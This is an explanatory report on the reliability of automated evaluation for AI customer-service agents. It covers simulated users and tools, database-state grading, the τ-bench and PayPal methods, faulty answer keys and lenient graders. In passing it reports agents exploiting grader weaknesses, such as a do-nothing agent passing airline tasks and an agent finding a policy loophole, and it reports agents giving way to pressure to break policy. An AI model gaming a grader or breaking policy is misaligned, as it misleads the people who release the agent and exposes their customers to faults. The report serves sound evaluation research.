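# Reliability of automated evaluation for AI agents: what firms need before using it for release decisions

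## What automated agent evaluation is and what firms ask of it

An AI agent is a large language model with access to other software. A customer-service agent, for example, reads a customer's message, looks up the order in the company's records, issues or declines a refund, and writes back. It works over several steps and chooses most of them itself. Automated agent evaluation tests such a system without real customers. A second language model plays the customer, and a third model or an ordinary program grades the result. Firms use the grades to find faults and to compare models. Some also use them to decide whether to release a new version, which requires a much more reliable evaluation because a wrong grade can expose customers to a faulty agent.

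An agent includes a model, the instructions the firm has written for it, the tools (functions in the firm's software that the model can call) and the code that passes messages between them. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likens testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. A firm that changes any part of the agent has a new agent to test, even if the model stays the same. A release decision usually compares a candidate, the proposed new version, with the incumbent, the version customers talk to now.

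### One run of a refund request

The tester first writes a task, which is a single test case. For a customer who wants a refund for an $80 blender, the task specifies what the customer wants, the facts at the start, and the conditions for success. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes 208 tasks that the payments company PayPal wrote for its own agents. In these tasks, the simulated user (the language model playing the customer) gets the goal and the customer's own facts, such as an order number. The tools get the starting state of the company's records. Only the grader gets the expected final records and the expected conduct of the agent. The agent has to get the facts it needs by asking the simulated user or looking them up with the tools.

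A run is one complete attempt at the task, and it might go like this:

1. The simulated user writes that the blender arrived broken and asks for a refund.
2. The agent asks for the order number, and the simulated user supplies it.
3. The agent calls one tool to verify the customer's identity and another to fetch the refund policy, and reads what comes back.
4. The agent calls the refund tool for $80. The tool changes the order record and returns a confirmation.
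5. The agent tells the customer what it has done, and the simulated user ends the conversation.
6. A grader scores the run.

PayPal's simulated user ends a conversation by sending a fixed marker once its goal seems met. Otherwise, the conversation stops after ten turns.

The messages, tool calls and tool results together make up the run's trajectory. A grader can read the trajectory or inspect the records, and the two methods can give different results, since an agent may write that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a refund task that uses both kinds of grader. A program checks that the ticket is marked as resolved and the refund as processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation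 and finished within ten turns. A judge, a language model that grades against written criteria, reads the conversation for things a program cannot easily test: whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had fetched.

State-based scoring grades an agent by the final state of the records, regardless of the steps it took to get there. Some teams produce those records by running the agent against working software with a test database. PayPal's team instead simulates the tools with language models that return invented but consistent results, and uses another model to infer from the tool calls what the database would now contain. Its judge then classifies each run as completed, failed because of the agent's error, or failed because of the simulated user's error. The last category is useful because a simulated customer who gives the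 wrong order number can make a good agent fail a run it would otherwise have completed.

### Why scripts and replayed transcripts fail

A firm could test older chatbots against a list of questions and stored answers. Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025), written by engineers who had built a chatbot for a client's internal change-management process, makes the standard complaint that a language model can answer the same request correctly in several ways, so comparing its reply with one stored answer marks good answers as wrong.

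A tester can replay an old conversation by feeding the customer's lines from a real transcript to the candidate one at a time and grading the replies. This works for the first reply, but later recorded lines may not fit what the candidate has said. Suppose the incumbent asked for an order number and the candidate asks for an email address. The next recorded line is still an order number, so the customer seems to ignore the question and the candidate asks again. A few turns later, the recorded customer thanks the candidate for a refund nobody has issued. No real customer would have said these lines after the candidate departed from the transcript, so a replay can test a single reply to a fixed history but not whether the agent would have brought the conversation to a good end.

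Fixed expectations cause similar trouble when a test checks how an agent uses tools. An agent may find an order by its number or by searching on the customer's name and postcode, and either way can lead to the same correct refund. Anthropic advises against checking for an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. In one flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the written policy, reached a better result for the customer, and failed the test as written.

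Microsoft's engineers used a looser comparison. They list the function calls a task should produce, then compute the share of those calls, and of their arguments, that the agent made. The overall score is the average of the two shares. Unwanted calls do not lower it, although in an agent that can send money, such a call may be the most important part of the trajectory. The engineers track unwanted calls separately, and their sample output shows a figure of 0.88 for unwanted arguments beside a perfect overall score of 1.0.

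### The origin of the design in τ-bench

Most of these methods go back to a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combined a customer played by a language model, a written company policy, a check of the database at the end, and repeated runs of every task. According to the paper, earlier dialogue tests had replayed conversations from a fixed collection, used simulated users that followed hand-written rules, or recruited people online to play the customer.

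The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For the retail tasks, the database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change a record. For instance, the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The software enforces some rules, returning an error if the agent tries a payment method that is not on file for the customer. The agent must apply other rules unaided, such as how many free bags an airline passenger gets at each membership level.

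One retail task casts the simulated user as Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. Yao and colleagues rewrote such instructions until, as far as they could tell, only one final database could satisfy them, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to catch ambiguities. Scoring then needs no judge:

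r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts (for Davis, 54.04 and 41.64). Each value is 0 otherwise, and a run passes only when both are 1.

Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly because an agent can pass it once and fail it the next time. They reported pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded in about 61% of single retail runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%. They also acknowledged that the scoring can miss policy violations. If an agent returns the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation, it breaks the policy, but the database still matches the expected result.

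Researchers have continued to use this design beyond its original tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses the retail and airline tasks from a successor, τ²-bench, to compare four grading methods against human labels. Sierra's *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI developer can build agents. The developer receives a company's records, a client with requirements and a limit on running costs, and must build a complete customer-service agent, which is then scored on held-out simulated users.

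### Reliability and validity

An evaluation is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated on an unchanged agent. It is valid if the result reflects what the firm wants to know about real use. Both ideas come from measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the theory to language-model judges, separates random from systematic error. Repeating an evaluation reveals random error, and averaging the results reduces it, but systematic error is the same in every run, so repetition can't reveal it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats consistent scoring and validity as two necessary conditions for relying on a benchmark score.

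τ-bench itself supplied a clean example of an evaluation that repeats perfectly and measures the wrong thing. Some airline tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse and leave the database alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returns empty replies. It looks up no reservation and applies no rule. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, ahead of a GPT-4o agent at 35%. The result would be the same on every repeat, because an agent that never touches the database always leaves it unchanged. Nor does pass^k help. Requiring eight successes out of eight drags down the score of an agent that tries, and leaves the empty one at 38%.

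Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. They distinguish task validity from outcome validity, which requires that a pass mean the task succeeded. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, they found that seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity.

When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions in the original τ-bench study, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of those passes must have come from common sense about shopping, so a firm would have been wrong to treat the retail score as a measure of obedience to company policy. The same change cut the score from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026)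 identifies 13 airline tasks in which the agent is explicitly pressured to violate policy, and measures how often it gives way. An agent with a good overall score can still do badly if a firm's customers push harder than the simulated ones.

An agent's reliability is different from the reliability of its evaluation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of its failures, and safety, meaning limited harm when it does fail. The paper reports that across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For a task on which a share p of runs succeeds, its measure of consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds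 or always fails, so it needs to be read alongside the success rate. An evaluation can be entirely reliable even when the agent is erratic. For example, an evaluation that finds p close to one half this week and again next week gives repeatable results, even though the agent's success varies from run to run.

### Three release questions

A firm deciding on a release may be asking any of these:

- Is the candidate better than the incumbent?
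- Does the candidate meet an absolute bar, such as a minimum share of refund requests that it handles correctly?
- Are serious failures rare enough?

A flawed evaluation does the least harm when a firm uses it to compare a candidate agent with the incumbent. Suppose a lenient grader passes every good run and a fifth of the bad ones. An incumbent that truly succeeds 70% of the time scores 76%, and a candidate that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 84%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the candidate still ranks higher. For this to work, both agents must face the same tasks and the grader must make errors at the same rates for both. A grader that favors one agent's writing style would bias the comparison.

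If the firm instead sets an absolute bar of 82%, the same candidate's measured score passes but its true score does not, and there is no second score to cancel the error. To use an absolute bar, the firm has to know how large its grader's errors are, and its test tasks have to come in roughly the proportions that customers bring. The choice of tasks alone can change the score considerably. Anthropic recommends separating regression tests, which cover what the agent could already do and should pass at nearly 100%, from capability tests, which deliberately start from a low pass rate. A score of 84% may be excellent on capability tests but is alarming on regression tests.

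Averages are least useful for serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well. They compute safety separately, as one minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. This score can still hide serious failures, since an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99. It seems better to count high-severity failures separately, over many runs of tasks that give the agent an opportunity to commit them. If 200 independent runs produce no such failure, the true rate could still be about 1.5% at 95% confidence, which would mean 150 failures in every 10,000 conversations.

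### How firms use automated results

Through the summer of 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed businesses on whether they would release on automated evidence alone. Plumb (2026) reported the August results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let production changes through on automated evaluation without human review, for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building systems to permit this within a year, bringing the total to 56%, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

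The two waves are only loosely comparable. August had 140 respondents, of whom 16% deployed no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. A news brief from Renascence puts the July wave at 108 enterprises. VentureBeat drew both waves from its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part, and the respondents were different each time. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 53% of the August group and 44% of the July one. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so seniority cannot explain the whole drop, but other differences between the groups might. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is faster than companies normally change their software. In an earlier wave, reported by Machine Learning Times, about two-thirds allowed or were working toward release on automated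 evaluation alone. The figures support the claim that a majority of this readership is open to such releases for some changes, but they are too weak to establish that this openness has declined.

Firms have been much more willing to automate release decisions than to trust the tests behind them. In that earlier wave, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, and half had shipped an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer. In August, 61% of respondents at organizations that test before deployment reported at least one such failure in the previous 12 months.

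*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and interviews with 20 teams. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose several. Of these, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a language-model judge and 42% used rule-based checks. Every interviewed team that used a judge also used human review, in which experts checked low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no curated set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and live A/B tests, in which real customers randomly get one version or the other.

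Pan and colleagues present these numbers as qualitative evidence and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of prevalence. Many respondents probably came through the researchers' own networks, and 52% of the surveyed agents served a firm's employees, where mistakes usually do less harm than with outside customers. Pan and colleagues also asked about testing methods, whereas VentureBeat asked who has the authority to release. A firm can employ people to read transcripts and still release minor changes on the basis of an automated score.

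The interviews better explain why so many teams had no task set. Regulated fields had little public data to start from, and two teams spent months collecting and labeling their own. A team that builds voice agents found a standard benchmark infeasible because each client had its own tools and localized dialogue. Another team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approvals, learned whether the agent had been right only much later, from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

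## Building the test environment: working software or simulated tools

To test an agent that looks up accounts and moves money, a firm needs to give it either working software or simulated tools to act on. Working software is a copy of the firm's own systems, running on an invented database. With simulated tools, a language model reads each tool call and makes up a reply. Working software takes longer to build, but it records exactly what the agent changed. Simulated tools need far less engineering, but the firm has to show that the made-up replies are good enough to grade by.

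### Working software and exact checks

AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which coding agents operate a set of imitation apps, shows how much work building a test environment can take. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal cite reported figures of about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 for the benchmark, and some 1,800 unit tests, built over 14 months. A firm with a staging system (an internal copy of its software on which engineers try out changes) already has much of the code it needs. It still has to write starting records for every task and restore them before every run.

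Test environments also need upkeep. Zhu and colleagues advise freezing the environment, citing OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark that relied on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 points. But if a firm freezes its test copy, the copy gradually stops resembling the product as the product changes.

In return, the firm can grade by exact comparison. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes the grader for the banking tasks in a recent extension of τ-bench. It replays the reference actions on a fresh database, then compares the result with the agent's database field by field. This comparison always gives the same verdict for the same two databases, while a grader that uses a language model may not. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave the judge of another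 benchmark, MCP-Atlas, identical input twice with its randomness set to zero, and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for a sound comparison of states:

- The expected states must include every outcome a successful agent could reach. If policy lets the customer with the broken blender choose store credit or a card refund, and the task leaves the choice open, both must pass.
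- The comparison must cover records that should stay the same, so that it catches an agent that refunds the blender and also cancels another order.
- The expected change must be complicated enough that an agent cannot produce it by accident or by doing nothing.

### How PayPal infers the records

PayPal's method, which Chuang and colleagues call proxy state-based evaluation, still compares final records but has no database. Instead, a model called the state tracker infers the records from the trajectory and writes an account of them, called the proxy state.

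Take an invented customer, Dana, who has $40 in her payment account and wants to add $100 from her bank. The task file would have five parts:

| Part of the task file | Content for Dana's top-up | Components that read it |
|---|---|---|
| User goal | Add $100 from the bank account ending in 4821 | Simulated user, judge |
| User facts | Dana's name and email address | Simulated user, judge |
| System facts | Balance $40; verified bank account 4821; expired card 9917 | Simulated tools, state tracker, judge |
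| Expected final state | Balance $140; one $100 transfer from 4821 | Judge |
| Expected agent behavior | Confirm the amount and source first; report the new balance afterwards | Judge |

The agent can only query the account tools, query the shopping tools, or write to the customer. It phrases its queries in ordinary language, and the tools return structured data. Dana's run might go as follows.

1. The simulated user asks to add $100 from the bank account. The agent asks the account tool for the balance and the linked payment sources.
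2. The simulated tool composes a reply from the system facts, the current proxy state and the agent's query. It returns a balance of $40, the bank account and the expired card. A lookup changes nothing, so the proxy state still shows $40.
3. The agent asks Dana to confirm a $100 transfer from account 4821, and the simulated user agrees.
4. The agent requests the transfer. The simulated tool replies that it succeeded.
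5. The state tracker reads the whole trajectory up to this point and infers a balance of $140 and one transfer. Had the tool reported a declined payment, the balance would have stayed at $40.
6. The agent checks the balance again. The simulated tool now reads $140 from the proxy state, so its answer fits the transfer.
7. The agent tells Dana the new balance, and the simulated user ends the conversation.
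8. The judge compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with the last two parts of the task file, and marks the goal as completed.

In step 5, the tracker rereads the full history because, if it only updated its previous answer, one mistake could carry through the rest of the run.

This judge also separates the agent's errors from the simulated user's. A second judge looks for fabrications, which Chuang and colleagues call hallucinations. A tool hallucination is a tool reply that neither the system facts nor the agent's query supports, such as an invented $2 fee. A user hallucination is a statement by the simulated user that conflicts with the user's goal or facts, or with what the agent has said.

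This setup is vulnerable because its components depend on one another. Suppose the agent tries to charge the expired card and the simulated tool wrongly approves it. The tracker raises the balance in response to the success message, and the next balance lookup appears to confirm the charge. PayPal's real software would presumably have declined the card. The judge can still catch the mistake here because the task file names the bank account as the source, but it would miss the mistake if the file gave only the final balance. *EnvSimBench* (2026) calls the general problem circular validation and avoids it by checking each simulated step against an answer computed by an ordinary program.

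Unlike working software, simulated tools let a team test an agent on a tool that engineers have not built yet. Chuang and colleagues add that the task files then help specify how the finished tool should behave.

### The evidence for PayPal's method

The 208 tasks are synthetic and cover shopping and account management. PayPal used 157 for training and held out 51 for testing. Each agent ran every test task 10 times, for a total of 510 runs per agent. Under the default setup, the fabrication judge found tool hallucinations in 1.33% of runs and user hallucinations in 0.67%.

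Those rates depend on the task files being complete. When Chuang and colleagues deleted a random share of the system facts, tool hallucinations rose steadily with the share deleted. User hallucinations rose in the same way when they deleted user facts. A language model that lacks a fact tends to make one up. If Dana's file did not mention the card and the agent asked about cards, the simulated tool might invent a valid one.

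Tool hallucinations also rose from 1.33% to 3.61% when a weaker model was used as the state tracker, with standard errors of 0.53 and 0.88 points. The increase is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. An increase is plausible because the tools read the tracker's output.

The default simulated user is a "power user" who states everything clearly at the start. User error accounted for 3.55% of runs with this user, 5.14% with a confused user, and 5.50% with an ambiguous user, who leaves out key information at first. User hallucinations also rose, to 1.87% with the confused user and 2.75% with the ambiguous one, so the low default rates apply to the type of customer that is easiest to simulate.

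To check the tracker, three people judged 50 of its updates, each taken just after a tool call. By majority vote, they found 46 (92%) correct. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 97%. The share of wrong verdicts can differ from the 8% error rate per update, because the tracker rereads the history every time and may correct itself before the run ends. But a wrong balance mid-run can also lead the agent to do something it otherwise wouldn't have done, such as repeating a transfer.

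Simulation errors would probably do the most damage in long conversations. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, completed 74.75% of conversations with one or two turns but only 42.75% of those with five or more. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer conversations being more difficult. Simulation errors could also contribute, but they can't explain the whole drop, because a fine-tuned version of the same model completed 69.44% of the long conversations.

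#### Two figures for agreement with people

According to the abstract, the judge and human experts agreed more than 90% of the time. The appendix gives 82.7% for goal completion, the label a release decision would use, and 94.7% for each kind of hallucination. It describes a stricter measure, three-way agreement, which counts a conversation only if both experts and the judge gave it the same label.

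For a yes-or-no label, the two measures have a fixed relation. Whenever three raters are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree. With 17.3% of conversations not unanimous, the average agreement between pairs is:

1 − (2/3 × 0.173) = 0.885

So on goal completion, the judge could have matched the experts more than 90% of the time only if the experts matched each other less than about 85% of the time. The abstract's figure may simply be the average of 82.7, 94.7 and 94.7, which is 90.7. That average would make the judge look better than it is, because hallucinations are so rare here that a rater who never reported one would almost always agree with the others.

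The percentages also don't fit the sample size. In a sample of 50 conversations, each one counts for two percentage points, so neither 82.7% nor 94.7% is possible. Both figures do fit a count out of 150, which is what 50 conversations would give if the team had compared the three raters pair by pair. If so, the table's figures are pairwise agreement under the wrong label, and unanimous agreement on goal completion would be only 74%. Either way, "over 90%" overstates how well the judge recognizes a completed goal.

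#### The same agents under other simulators and judges

Chuang and colleagues reran five agents with other models in the supporting roles. The scores are percentages of runs completed:

| Agent's model | Default setup | GPT-5 simulators and tracker, Gemini judge | Gemini in all supporting roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.76 | 75.78 | 86.59 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.34 | 71.89 | 79.96 |
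| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.08 | 65.79 | 70.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.74 | 62.22 | 68.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.64 | 53.75 | 64.59 |

The order is the same in every column. Gemini also showed no sign of favoring its own family, since the Gemini agent scored lower with Gemini in all the supporting roles than under the default setup. This is good evidence that the method can rank agents that differ as much as these do.

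The scores themselves are much less stable. A firm with a pass mark of 80% would accept the GPT-5 agent in the first column and reject the same agent in the second. The margins between agents also change. The fine-tuned Qwen model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points under the default setup, and by 6.1 and 9.4 points under the other two. A rule requiring a five-point improvement would therefore reject the Qwen model under the default setup and accept it under the others. A firm that changes the model behind its simulator or judge should rerun its current agent before comparing others with it, and set a new pass mark if it uses one.

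All these results come from inside the simulation, and none of them compares a simulated tool with PayPal's real one. They show that the method is fairly consistent with itself and with the judgments of people who read its transcripts.

### Comparing simulated replies with real ones

*Gecko* (2026) compared the two by having a judge decide whether agents had succeeded at a set of function-calling tasks, using either real or simulated tools. The judge recognized 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, and it caught 87.5% of the failures in both cases. Simulation therefore made the judge more likely to reject a successful run, but no more likely to pass a failed one. That is the safer kind of error for a release decision, but when two agents are compared, the one that relies more heavily on the worst-simulated tools would lose more deserved passes.

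Error messages seem to be especially hard to imitate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested simulators on 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures, with 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, restoring the exact conditions before each one. A simulator that had only the documentation produced generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. A simulator coded from observations of the tools' behavior roughly tripled two measures of textual similarity to the real replies. If a simulator returns only generic errors such as "request failed", a test can't show whether an agent can use specific error codes to decide what to do next.

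A firm with production logs can run a similar test. It replays recorded tool calls, including failed ones, in a simulator given the same starting records, then compares the simulator's replies with the logged ones. It can judge the replies by criteria from the grading instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project that trains models to imitate environments: the right format, correct facts, consistency with earlier calls, and proper handling of empty results and errors. The instructions allow reasonable variation in live numerical data, such as prices.

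The logs can also supply the replies. *Firefly* (2026) stores the output of real tool calls. When an agent makes an equivalent call, it gets the stored output unchanged. If the call differs in a minor detail, a language model adapts a stored output, and if nothing suitable exists, the agent gets an error. During evaluation, 78.9% of replies were exact copies of real ones. This should work well for lookups, such as searching for products or reading policy documents. It is less suited to Dana's top-up, because a balance recorded last week cannot reflect a transfer the agent made a minute ago.

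### Faulty tasks and faulty checks

Even perfect software gives wrong grades if the task or the expected answer is wrong. The history of τ-bench shows how common such errors are and how long they can remain in a widely used test.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study done for Amazon, reviewed every airline and retail task in the benchmark. In one retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, it required issuing a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. Instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one. The reviewers estimated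 that the errors had capped scores at about 70% for airline tasks and 92% for retail.

Repairing the tasks changed the scores by very different amounts:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

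On the airline tasks, GPT-5 rose from last place to first, gaining almost 34 points. The scores are averages of three runs on 50 tasks, so a gap of a few points may be chance, but a gain this large is not. Comparing two agents on the same tasks is safe only if the faults lower both scores equally, and here they did not, probably because an agent that follows the policy closely loses more points when the answer key violates that policy.

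Later reviewers found more faults in the benchmark's tasks. Princeton University's agent leaderboard keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, as listed on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its *Key Findings* report that measured safety and predictability improved for almost every model once the faulty tasks were removed, so some apparently unsafe conduct was the result of bad grading. Sierra adopted corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in its newer τ³-Bench. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) then translated the benchmark into Japanese for *J-tau* and found another 6 airline and 12 retail tasks that needed repair. One had included cancelled flights in the total cost of a customer's upcoming trips.

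On those six airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% in English before the repairs and 77.8% in Japanese after them. Each score covers only 18 runs, and the language changed along with the tasks. The change of language probably hid part of the gain from the repairs, because on the 41 unaltered airline tasks the same model scored 95.1% in English and 85.4% in Japanese.

Yano and colleagues also found an error in the code that added up the scores. If an agent returned an empty message or a malformed tool call, the program treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the run out of the average if the problem persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty responses and still scored 93.3%. Counting such runs as failures lowered its score to 28.7%. Strong models' scores hardly changed. A run that leaves the customer without an answer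 should count as a failure unless the test equipment was at fault.

#### Finding the faults

Some of these faults make a task impossible, and a tester can find them by reading failed runs. Yano and colleagues ran a strong model three times on every task and examined the tasks it failed at least twice. *SENTINEL* replayed 2,572 failed runs of the banking tasks against the answer keys and found tasks that no correct agent could pass. Some of the faults were in the tools, so editing the task could not fix them.

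Reading failures will not reveal a check that is too lenient, since bad runs then appear among the passes. Zhang and colleagues look for these by feeding the grader runs whose correct verdict they already know:

- the reference solution, which must pass;
- a run that does nothing, which must fail;
- near-misses, made by removing one step from the reference or changing one value slightly, which must fail;
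- the reference with a harmless extra lookup, which must pass.

They applied this to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and scored every run with the real grader. The grader judged every run correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, catching an average of only 53% of each task's near-misses. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the empty run passed the database comparison, and on 23 of these it earned full marks. The grader never rejected a run for a harmless extra lookup. Many lenient checks therefore remained after the earlier audits, including the do-nothing problem that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025.

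For Dana's top-up, the near-misses would include a transfer of $99, a transfer from the expired card, and two transfers of $100. The same test works with simulated tools. The tester writes these trajectories by hand and runs them through the state tracker and the judge. The test takes little effort, and a release decision would be hard to justify if it relied on a task set that nobody had tested this way.

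Generating tasks with a language model makes such checks more necessary. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), people reviewed 580 generated tasks in addition to automatic validation and found that 101, about one in six, needed correction. *Anchor* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by deriving the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the check from a single specification. If the transfer amount is specified in only one place, the customer's request and the answer key will use the same amount, but both can still be wrong about company policy.

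### What simulated tools cannot test

A simulated tool has no real system behind it that could fail. *PhGPO* (2026), which trains and tests agents on simulated tools, lists this as one advantage, because the agent avoids service outages and cannot affect anything outside the test. For a release decision, however, the missing system is a gap in the test. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), who use simulated tools at the bank Nubank, acknowledge in *Screen Before You Serve* that the method tests dialogue and tool use but not the backend.

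Suppose the payment system debits Dana's bank account and then times out before confirming. A careful agent would check the balance before sending the transfer again. A tester can script the timeout into a simulated tool to see whether the agent does this. But a second request takes another $100 only if the payment software fails to recognize the duplicate, and the tester has to run that software to find out. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that most models coped well with the technical faults that testers injected, which offers some reassurance about the agents but none about a particular firm's software.

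Simulated tools also don't reproduce real response times. A simulated fraud check takes as long as the language model needs to write the result, however long the real check would take. PayPal's runs stop after ten turns regardless of the time elapsed, so an agent that makes six slow calls before each reply can score as well as one that makes two, even though real customers may leave during the longer wait.

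PayPal's inferred records last for one conversation. A real bank transfer can stay pending for days, and a customer may cancel it in the app while still talking to the agent, or come back the next morning to ask where the money is. A tester can write a pending transfer into the starting facts of a new task, but that state would be imagined by the tester rather than left behind by the agent.

Side effects are harder to notice, because the state tracker's only evidence of changes is the tool calls and their replies. A real transfer might also use up a daily limit, trigger a fraud review or send an email. If the simulated reply leaves these out, so will the proxy state. The check that Zhu and colleagues require on records that should not change is much weaker here than with a real database, because the judge can confirm only that no unwanted change appeared in the transcript.

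A sensible division is to use simulated tools to cover a wide range of requests and conversations, and to run a smaller set of tasks on a staging system, especially those that move money or alter an account. Staging also has gaps. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents that is unrelated to Amazon's paper of the same name, runs agents in working sandboxes and notes that these omit cloud access rules, permissions for multiple users, long-running services and company policy controls. If the test account can edit every record, a passing run doesn't show whether production permissions would block a legitimate transfer or stop a bad one.

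## Checking that simulated users behave like real ones

Working software records exactly what an agent changed, but the agent's actions depend on what the customer tells it. The simulated user is therefore part of the measurement, and the same agent scores higher when that user is more helpful.

For example, a simulated Dana might open her top-up request with the amount, the last four digits of the bank account and her email address, so the agent only has to make the transfer. A real customer might type "add 100" and wait. The agent then has to ask where the money should come from, and it might choose the expired card by mistake. It gets a second chance if the customer points out the mistake, but the run fails if the customer agrees without reading or gives up.

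*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, gave its name and postcode in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. A person playing the same customer typed only a name and postcode, got a lookup error, tried a user ID, answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order, and needed eight turns.

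### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 original τ-bench tasks with people playing the customer. They recruited 451 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant received a customer's instructions, chatted with the agent as that customer, and then filled in a survey. The researchers collected three conversations per task, 495 in total. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, so the comparison isolates the effect of the customer.

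The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. A firm that required a 70% success rate would release the agent after testing it with that simulator, but not after testing it with people.

The simulated customers also wrote differently:

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
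| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Turns proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

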